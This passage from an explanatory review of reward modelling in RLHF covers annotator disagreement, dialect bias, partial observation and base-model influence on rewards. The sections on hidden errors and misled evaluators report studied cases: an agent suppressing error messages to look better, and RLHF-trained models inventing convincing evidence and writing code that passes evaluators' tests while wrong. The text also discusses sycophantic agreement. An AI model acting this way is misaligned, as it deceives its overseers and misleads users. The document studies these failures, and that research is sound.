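The link to jailbreaks is weaker than the table suggests. With the original labels, the instruction could be inferred from the prompt, because the harmlessness half consisted mostly of prompts written to provoke bad behaviour. To hide the instruction, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite one. The 25.1% therefore reflects mixed objectives that can't be inferred from the prompt, and the effect may be smaller with ordinary data. The researchers also didn't train a policy on any of these scores.

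### What pairwise choices leave out

A wide spread in annotators' choices doesn't show why they differ. Suppose annotators split evenly between two answers. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three situations that would produce this split. Every annotator might be choosing at random, half might firmly prefer one answer and half the other, or all of them might consider the answers equally good but be using a form that doesn't allow ties. Developers should probably respond differently in each case, but if the choices are anonymous, they can't tell the cases apart from the data, however many choices they collect.

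Two inexpensive additions separate these cases. Letting annotators abstain reveals ties. Asking the same annotator the same question twice separates firm disagreement from random choice, because people with firm views repeat their answers and people who choose at random often don't. Saravanan and colleagues measure lasting disagreement as twice the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person contradicts themselves. In the InstructGPT work, two annotators disagreed about 27% of the time. That disagreement would all be noise if individual annotators also reversed themselves 27% of the time, and all lasting if they never did. The formula is valid only if the repeated judgements are independent, so annotators who remember their earlier answer would make disagreement look firmer than it is. Saravanan and colleagues have tested their method only on simulated data.

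Knowing that annotators firmly disagree doesn't show what types of annotator there are. Suppose half of them rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly, as it also would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. The compromise answer, everyone's second choice, is B in the first population and A in the second, but no number of anonymous pairwise choices can tell the two populations apart.

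Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report that identifying the types requires rankings of at least three answers. Recording which choices came from the same person provides similar information, because everybody in the first population who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, and nobody in the second does. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise concludes that developers may need richer feedback than a choice between two answers.

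The strength of preferences is even harder to infer from votes. In a simple example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, half of the annotators gain 3 points from B instead of A and the others lose 1, so B is better on average. If half gain only 1 point and the others lose 3, A is better. The vote is tied in both cases if everyone picks the answer that is better for them.

Shirali and colleagues can recover the average score gap across annotator types by assuming that each type follows the Bradley-Terry formula, in which people with weak preferences contradict themselves more often. They collect a label from every type for each pair and keep only the unanimous pairs. Among these pairs, the odds of B being chosen over A are the product of each type's odds, so the log-odds are the sum of the types' score gaps, which is the average gap times the number of types.

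In a test with three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts, a reward model trained this way agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training on anonymous labels. However, this method wastes every pair on which the types disagree.

### Reward models and African American English

A reward model that learns mostly from one group may also judge answers less well for others. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. The study took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer, and used grammar and spelling rules to translate the prompts and answers into African American Language. Every model picked the better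 answer less often after translation, by 4 percentage points on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

One of their examples resembles the ibuprofen question. Among answers to a request for help interpreting blood test results, a reward model scored the one that recommended a health professional higher. When the answers were in African American Language, it scored the one that enthusiastically agreed to look at the results higher.

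All 17 models also favoured mainstream English replies to prompts in African American Language. This preference is less clearly harmful than the models' lower accuracy, because in a study cited by Mire and colleagues, speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

Some of the drop may come from the translation. Speakers of the dialect rated the naturalness of one of the two rule sets at only about 3 out of 5. When Mire and colleagues compared paired texts written by people, without prompts, slightly more models gave the higher score to the African American Language version than to the mainstream one. They suggest that preference datasets contain too little African American Language, but they did not test this by training a reward model on more of it.

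More recently, *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested ten reward models and found no uniform penalty for African American English. Yang took reasoning problems from an existing dataset with each one in both standard and African American English, attached the same correct answer to both versions, and compared the scores. Eight models showed a significant difference, but the differences were small and their direction varied by subject. Algorithm problems scored higher in standard English, while logic and planning problems scored higher in African American English.

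This result is compatible with the earlier one because Yang compared the same answer under two different prompts. A shift in score that depends only on the prompt has no effect on the trained policy, as the previous section showed. Mire and colleagues' accuracy test compares two answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters for training.

### Choosing how to handle disagreement

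One response is to choose the voting rule deliberately. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, sets out conditions a good rule should meet, and *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) checks reward fitting against two of them. Pareto optimality requires that if everybody prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer ranks higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's choices between pairs of answers form a consistent ranking, the scores reproduce it.

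Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality but violates majority consistency, as the ibuprofen example shows. If the score must be a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer, standard fitting can violate both properties. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) outlines the proof, which uses two answers with almost identical features. Everybody prefers the same one, but the weights that minimise the total loss give the other a slightly higher score.

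Researchers have found ways to fix this. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a version of Copeland's rule that meets both conditions, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a way to meet them by reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), another reweighting stops near-copies of an answer from affecting the result.

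But the conditions come from elections, and *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) warns that some of them make no clear sense for a reward model, which doesn't pick a single winner. The conditions also don't help the low-income students in the Pell Grant example. With only two answers, Borda count and majority rule agree, and both favor the answer that leaves out the grant.

Personalised rewards would help those students. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that trains a few basic reward models on data labelled with annotators' identities and represents each person as a weighted mix of those models. A few comparisons from a new user are then enough to set that user's weights. Shirali and colleagues note that a shared policy may still be preferable where a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

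Putting the missing information in the prompt may be simpler. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward model's error is at most its error when given the right context plus the change in its judgement when it uses the wrong one.

One dataset for measuring how well reward models use context has more than 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses the preference. A reward model that didn't see the context was right 51% of the time, about as good as guessing. With the context, it was right 86.7% of the time, and a model trained on such examples reached 98.5%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples, which were deliberately made easy to judge once the context was known. On another dataset where context matters, the trained model reached 78.7%.

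Real users often leave out the context. Pitis and colleagues found that a model could infer a useful profile of a user from 16 to 32 earlier choices, but a first-time user asking about ibuprofen has no earlier choices for the model to use.

All these methods try to preserve or balance disagreement. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that whether they should depends on why developers ask annotators. If annotators are standing in for the designers, the designers can write down a standard and overrule anyone who departs from it. If annotators provide evidence about a fact, expertise should count for more than how many annotators agree. Each person's preference counts in its own right only if annotators have authority to decide on behalf of the public, in which case they must be a representative sample.

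This is a good reason to choose one standard deliberately. The developers of the admissions chatbot could decide that it should tell students about financial aid, whatever most customers prefer. They would not need to identify types of annotator, and outsiders could read the rule and object to it. But the developers' views would then replace everybody else's, and the developers may know little about the people they are deciding for.

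Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and treating each one differently. For the ibuprofen answers, pharmacists would judge whether the kidney warning is correct, and the company would decide whether its chatbot should send people to a pharmacist. Each user could choose between a paragraph and a page.

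## The assumption that annotators see and know enough to judge

A reward model learns which answers looked better to annotators. Those answers were better only if the annotators saw the relevant facts and judged them correctly. Someone comparing reports from two coding agents (language models that run commands on a computer) may not see every command the agents ran. Someone without medical training can read an entire answer about ibuprofen but can't tell whether its claim about kidneys is true.

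### Hidden errors and the annotator's guess

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical model of annotators who see only part of what happened. Call everything an agent does, with its consequences, a trajectory s, and let G(s) be its true value. The annotator sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and has to guess the rest. B(s′ | o) is the probability the annotator gives to trajectory s′ after seeing o. If the annotator follows the Bradley-Terry rule but compares expected values under these guesses, the reward model learns, up to a constant,

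G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′),

where the sum runs over all trajectories s′. G_obs(s) is the value that s appears to have.

In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. Installing only the driver is worth 1, installing both is worth 11, and a failed CUDA installation is worth −4. The agent can also suppress error messages. Suppose a hidden failure is worth −5, because the user would rather know about it.

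An annotator who sees a log that mentions only the driver can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. If both seem equally likely, the log looks worth 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (−5) = −2. An openly logged failure looks worth −4, so hiding it gains 2 points. Hiding looks better than logging unless the annotator is more than 5/6 sure that a silent log conceals a failure. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent's options compare as follows:

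| Agent's choice | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on the apparent values favours hiding errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its apparent value and its average overestimation error are both higher. The overestimation error for each trajectory is max(0, G_obs − G). In this example, the average error rises from 0 to 1.5. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

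A suspicious annotator causes a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs only 10% of the time, and the annotator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping after the driver is then the best choice, with a true return of 1, but the annotator estimates its return at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA and logging any failure has a return of −2.5, which the annotator estimates correctly, so training favours the worse choice. This is called overjustification, where the policy has a lower true return than the reference policy and a lower average underestimation error, max(0, G − G_obs), with G the true return and G_obs the annotator's estimate.

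Lang and colleagues prove that if no policy that looks best to annotators is actually best, then a policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, provided that a given trajectory always produces the same observation. A policy's apparent value equals its true value plus its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. Compared with a policy that is actually best, one that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value. It must therefore have more overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which is overjustification.

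### Correcting for what annotators believed

If developers knew B, they could search for true values that explain the annotators' choices, instead of treating G_obs as G. Lang and colleagues prove that the choices would then determine G up to a constant and any change that leaves the annotator's expected value the same for every observation.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the annotator considers the two cases equally likely, we can infer from the annotator's choices only that their average value is 11. Both cases could be worth 11, but the installation with visible errors could also be worth 1 and the one with suppressed errors 21. A policy trained on the second pair of values would suppress errors, and more labels of the same kind would not correct it.

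In four simulated settings, training that accounted for the annotator's beliefs found the best policy three times, while ordinary training never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because under their theory the annotator's choices in that setting should have left the values ambiguous. When the choices leave no ambiguity, they prove that small mistakes about the annotator's beliefs cause only small mistakes about the values.

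However, nobody could write down a probability for every possible history of a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes describing beliefs by features instead, such as whether code is valid or has a security vulnerability. Suppose an evaluator gives 5 points to a valid program whose vulnerability they missed, and −3 to a valid program whose vulnerability they noticed. If developers know what the evaluator believed, they can infer that validity is worth 5 and a vulnerability −8, so the first program's true value is −3. Without an example in which the evaluator noticed the vulnerability, a reward that favours vulnerabilities would fit the feedback equally well.

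To make this inference, developers must know which features matter to the evaluator, how strongly each one is present, and how strongly the evaluator believed it was. The inference also requires the value to be a weighted sum of the features. Developers who could already detect every vulnerability would need the evaluator only to tell them how bad vulnerabilities are.

Lang and Forré relax the requirement by allowing a richer set of features, from which the evaluator's own features can be computed. They suggest taking the richer set from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, but their work is theoretical and they have not tried this.

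### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Even annotators who see everything may not be judging outcomes. For example, suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point per step and starts five steps from its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. The robot loses 2 points in both, so a model that adds up the rewards in each clip predicts that annotators will be evenly split. Most people would presumably prefer the first clip.

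*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people compare regret, which is how much the agent lost relative to the best it could have done. If every move has a certain result,

regret = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)],

where V is the best total still achievable from a position. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first clip and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second. In the paper's evaluations with human preferences, this model outperformed the one that adds up rewards, though its authors left tests with deep learning to future work.

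*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers developers who assume that people add up rewards when they actually compare regret. The reward these developers learn for each action is really its optimal advantage, which is zero for the best available action and negative for any other. A policy that maximises exact advantages still acts well in the setting where people made their comparisons. But if a robot loses 1 point per step and a road on its route closes, the original reward still identifies the best detour, while the learned advantages penalise the robot for leaving the closed route.

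Annotators of coding agents might prefer an agent that ran the tests over one that didn't, even when both produced the same correct code. Their labels would then record good practice, and a developer would be wrong to treat them as evidence about the code.

### An experiment on misled evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and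 run their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged the outputs of the model before and after RLHF on 250 questions, without knowing which version had produced each output.

The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one based on Chatbot Arena votes and one based on human judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

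| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, so the evaluators had not become lazy. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

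Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later re-examined this work in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems with the training setup. The code cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens during training, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to determine the right answer. The reward models didn't see the passage at all, so they could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't check it. In the programming task, the code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

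Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the reading task with full passages, a newer language model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they reintroduced the missing information problem but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model.

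The original experiment is therefore good evidence about an extreme case of partial observation, in which the reward cannot depend on whether the answer is right. We can learn little from it about how often ordinary RLHF misleads people when the reward model has the relevant facts. Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive to mislead exists, and note that it has affected real products trained on users' feedback.

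### Agreement with the user

People who can't check an answer may be swayed by whether it agrees with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness half of Anthropic's preference dataset, HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and used the comparisons to predict which answer the annotators had chosen. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. However, truthful answers also had an advantage, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

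Another experiment tested directly whether people could resist a persuasive falsehood. For each of 266 common misconceptions, crowd workers without internet access compared an answer that corrected the user with one that agreed convincingly. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The agreeing answers weren't flattering the workers, who were not the users holding these beliefs, so the workers seem to have lacked the knowledge to tell which answer was right.

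Agreeing with users is often appropriate because they are often right. To account for this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, re-examined HH-RLHF and two other datasets. An AI grader assessed whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer agreed with it. On two sets of examples, the grader matched human judgements about 92–93% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred answer was the one that agreed more with the user than the one that agreed less.

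| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF is therefore harmless in itself. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is more worrying. Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries, shows almost no overall preference for agreement, so the result probably depends on who the annotators are and what they are asked to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even harmless labels can cause problems, because if most users in a dataset are right, a reward model may learn to reward agreement whether or not the user is right.

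Training with a small β amplifies this bias, as it does other mistakes in the scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, to a first approximation, training increases agreement if the starting model's agreeing answers have a higher average reward than its other answers. Suppose 30% of its answers agree with a mistaken user, and all of those score 0.2 higher than the rest, a gap that corresponds to 55% of annotators preferring the agreeing answer. Training with β = 0.1 then raises the share of agreeing answers to 76%. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that prevents an increase. Applying such a penalty without checking whether the user was right would also discourage justified agreement.

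### Checking the labels

The cheapest check is to show annotators some pairs again. Repeating 5% of the pairs adds about 5% to the cost of labelling, but the same people have to come back. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. When they had called an answer only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases. The researchers therefore tested their models only on pairs where annotators had called one answer much better.

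Rerunning an AI judge is easier. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two small OpenAI models reversed about 14% of their verdicts on average when asked again. Both models were perfectly consistent on many of the 29 questions, but each reversed more than 20% of its verdicts on eight others.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also recommends varying the wording of the question and the order of the answers. In 18.6% of cases in the existing data it analyzed, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's view of whether a prompt was harmful. The result therefore depends heavily on whose labels count, though the remaining annotators weren't necessarily right. The paper points out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass a consistency test. Finding such differences in interpretation requires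 asking several questions about the same quality and recording who answered them.

Asking annotators to explain their choices is of limited use. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between AI answers, then secretly showed them the rejected answer as their choice. They missed the swap in 91% of 200 trials and often justified the answer they had rejected.

A reward model's accuracy is also a poor measure of label quality. When Wu randomly reversed 10% of the training labels, the accuracy of a small reward model fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Random reversals mainly shrink the score gaps without changing which answer wins. For example, reversing 10% of labels reduces a 73% majority to 68% and a score gap of 1 to 0.77. Mistakes on close calls do more harm than mistakes on clear ones. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal,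 whereas reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact.

None of these checks reveals a mistake that annotators make every time. To find such mistakes, developers need judges with more time, better tools or more expertise. Wen and colleagues' reading task shows how much time can matter. Three to five people who had read the passages without a time limit provided the correct answers. Measured against those answers, evaluators with three minutes were wrong 41–43% of the time even before RLHF, and guessing would have made them wrong 50% of the time.

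Such checks cost more. Wen and colleagues paid up to $3 per judgement for reading and $9 for programming, so one judgement on each of 500 outputs could cost up to $1,500 for reading or $4,500 for programming. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that tools for checking answers helped AI annotators most with advanced programming, and also with long factual answers, but gave mixed results in advanced mathematics. The tools also made annotation more expensive and complicated.

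Developers can easily compare labels with verified answers where these already exist. They can mix programs with known bugs, or misconceptions like those Sharma and colleagues used, into ordinary annotation work. Annotators who do well on these questions may still do poorly on open-ended ones. The check should also include outputs from the trained policy, because they may be harder to judge. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the evaluators' error rate rose from 31% on the initial policy's outputs to 46% on the trained policy's.

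Some questions have no verified answer, such as how bluntly a chatbot should tell someone that they behaved badly in an argument. Giving annotators more time on such questions can show that their considered judgement differs from their first impression, but developers still have to decide which of the two the reward model should learn.

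## What preference data leave open and the base model fills in

As the ibuprofen example showed, even expert labels can't distinguish confidence from correctness if the two always occur together. Something other than the labels then determines which one the reward model favours.

### Two features that always occur together

Suppose pharmacists label pairs of answers to the ibuprofen question, and in every pair one answer is confident and correct and the other is hesitant and wrong. They choose the confident, correct answer 95% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about 3. A reward model fits these labels if the points it gives for confidence and for correctness add up to about 3. The last two columns show how often each such model predicts that the confident answer wins.

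| Points for confidence | Points for correctness | Confident and correct against hesitant and wrong | Confident and wrong against hesitant and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 50% |
| 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | −1 | 95% | 99% |

All four fits have the same loss on the training data and the same accuracy on any test set of the same kind, although the last one penalises correct answers. Their predictions differ only on pairs that nobody labelled. With β = 1, training on the first reward multiplies the odds of the hesitant, correct answer against the confident, wrong one by 20, while training on the third divides those odds by 20.

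*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that several reward functions often fit the data equally well even when the data are infinite, so collecting more labels doesn't settle which one is right. Some differences between these functions are harmless, such as a bonus that depends only on the prompt, but the differences in the table are not.

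Training ends at one of these fits, and the base model influences which one. Suppose a reward model adds up two weighted signals, one for confidence and one for correctness, with weights that start at zero, and the base model represents confidence three times as strongly. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its signal, so the weight on confidence grows three times as fast. That weight also multiplies a signal that is three times as strong, so confidence adds nine times as many points as correctness, 2.7 against 0.3. The reward model then predicts that the confident, wrong answer beats the hesitant, correct one 92% of the time. If the base model instead represented correctness three times as strongly, the same labels would produce the opposite preference. Real networks are far more complicated, but they also start from the features the base model already has.

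### When the features sometimes come apart

Features of answers are rarely perfectly correlated. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives conditions under which labels determine preferences about new answers. The main condition is that every combination of the relevant features occurs in the data. Features such as completeness and brevity fail or nearly fail this condition, because few complete answers are short.

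To see what happens in between, they took answers from UltraFeedback already rated for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated labels from a known reward that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters, and varied how strongly the two ratings correlated in the training data. Then they tested the reward models on new answers with the same correlation as the training data and on answers where the correlation was negative.

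| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The values in the middle column barely change, so most of the problem would not show up on an ordinary test set. Only part of the drop comes from the training correlation, since accuracy falls by almost 5 points even without one. In the full UltraFeedback dataset, the two ratings have a correlation of 0.63, close to the value in the third row.

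If features are imperfectly correlated, enough data would eventually separate them, but that can take a lot of data. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that in simulated robot tasks, standard methods improved only marginally as the number of comparisons grew from 200 to 2,000. The paper attributes this to the extra comparisons reinforcing the same misleading features.

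Features of an answer can also correlate with who judges it. Medical experts, for example, ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated an extreme case with Anthropic's data, in which annotators who cared about helpfulness saw only ordinary requests and annotators who cared about harmlessness saw only provocative ones. They gave the reward models each annotator's goal. Even so, when they swapped the prompts between the two groups, all three designs predicted the annotators' choices correctly less than 55% of the time. Mixing the prompts during training improved all three.

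### Same data, different reward models

If preference labels don't fully determine the reward, reward models trained on the same labels should agree on answers similar to those in the training data and disagree on others. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* with T5, a small language model from Google. They pretrained it five times, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. They then trained five reward models from each pretrained copy, each with a different seed.

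At the largest size, the 25 reward models for summaries averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries, their choices differed more than half the time. Some of these summaries could have been nearly equal in quality. But reward models from other pretraining runs also scored a model's choices significantly lower than reward models from the same run did. Agreement fell further as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point.

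Reward models can score the same answer differently even when they share a base model and training data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten such models, all trained from one Gemma model. Their scores for the same answer had an average variance above 4, or a standard deviation of about 2 points, and constant offsets between the models did not explain the variance.

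Averaging several reward models cancels some of these accidental differences. Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging worked better when the models came from different pretraining runs. It could not remove mistakes that all the models shared, though, and policies trained for helpfulness still overused formulaic answer formats.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Differences between families of base models might have a particular direction, unlike differences between random seeds. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced a way to see these differences, called exhaustive token search, in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the complete answer. There were about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those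 built on Gemma 2. Scoring every token guarantees that the search finds the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" described earlier came from this search.

Two rankings of tokens are too few to establish a general pattern. In the 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues measured the difference across ten reward models that scored well on RewardBench, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. They wrote 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Each half used every combination of three adjectives, three phrases such as "of all time", and three ways of requesting a single word.

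The researchers measured values from word rankings using a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and validated. It lists words for agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills"), and for communion, meaning relationships with others ("friends", "love"). They compared the median rank of each group of words because raw scores from different reward models have no common scale.

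Given a prompt for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. With a prompt for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The reversal rules out the explanation that each family ranks certain words higher whatever the prompt. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists call medium.

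On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included more communion words than agency words in both families, so the families were more alike than the contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" suggests. The Gemma-based models favoured communion more strongly, averaging 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

A second dictionary, of moral vocabulary, gave less consistent results. For positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. With negative prompts, only the difference for care reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so a general tendency to rank those words higher, whatever the prompt, could explain them.

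This comparison alone can't establish that the base model is the cause. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion, and the developers used various datasets and training methods.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

Christian and colleagues therefore tested the language models themselves by computing the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. The same pattern, including the reversal for negative prompts, appeared both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in those that had only been pretrained.

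They also compared the two language models as if one were a reward-trained version of the other. The formula for the policy that results from training with a KL penalty can be solved for the reward. For any two language models π₁ and π₂, this gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)] + c(x),

where c(x) depends only on the prompt. This implicit reward is the one that would turn π₁ into π₂. It exists for any pair of models that give every answer some probability, even if nobody ever trained one into the other.

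The logarithm exaggerates differences between answers that neither model would give. If a meaningless string has a probability of one in a trillion under one model and one in a hundred million under the other, the log-ratio is 9.2. For a word with probabilities of 20% and 60%, it is only 1.1. So the researchers multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. The word then scores 0.44 and the meaningless string almost zero.

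To check this measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and tested whether various measures could recover them from the two models' probabilities. The weighted log-ratio did at least as well as every alternative.

The weighted measure compared Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B and ranked 85,517 tokens they share. "Freedom" came first, and "Love" came second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap tended to grow with model size. The difference is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of two small models, though these comparisons used a single prompt.

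The reward model presumably gets the preference from the base model's internal features, which it keeps. Matching patterns in the two models don't explain how this happens, and Christian and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

### How much preference data it takes

The best evidence that the base model causes the difference comes from reward models that the researchers trained themselves. They started from the instruction-following versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and otherwise trained both identically, with the same comparisons, Bradley-Terry loss, learning rate and batch size, for two passes through the data. One pair of models learned from about 77,000 comparisons in the Skywork dataset. The other pairs used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from the separate Unified Feedback dataset. Every 1,000 training steps, the researchers saved each model and used it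 to score the whole vocabulary again.

With the Skywork data, the gap between the Gemma and Llama reward models was widest at the first check. It narrowed as Gemma's model moved towards agency words and Llama's towards communion words, but the rankings settled about a third of the way through training, before the gap closed. More passes over the same comparisons would probably not have closed it.

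Larger datasets reduced the gap, but the source of the comparisons had little effect. The researchers estimate that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons. That number doesn't apply to other base models. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did, and its gap from the Llama-based model persisted at 106,000 comparisons.

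Two public reward models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. This is weak evidence about ordinary training, because their developers used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and that method may also preserve its preferences. The researchers' own runs have a similar limitation because they used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Training every weight might overwrite more of the base model.

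### From single words to full answers

Preference datasets consist mostly of sentences and paragraphs, so the base model should influence a reward model's scores most when the answer is a single word. A test with single words can therefore show that a base model's preference survived training, but it may overstate how much that preference matters in a paragraph about drug interactions, where the preference data constrain the scores more.

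Some scores also reflect habits of language more than values. Christian and colleagues (2025) found that many reward models gave higher scores to more common words, even after accounting for how positive the words were. They also searched for high-scoring sequences of several tokens, though such a search can only be approximate. The sequences they found resembled the results for single words, but many were ungrammatical or full of emojis. They did not formally test their main findings on longer answers.

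For *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, researchers compared how reward models with different base models ranked eight language models' complete answers to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu (a model derived from Llama) each ranked their own family's answers slightly higher than the other reward models did. This held when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. The base model thus affects scores for full answers too, but the preference could be for a familiar style rather than for values such as freedom or love.

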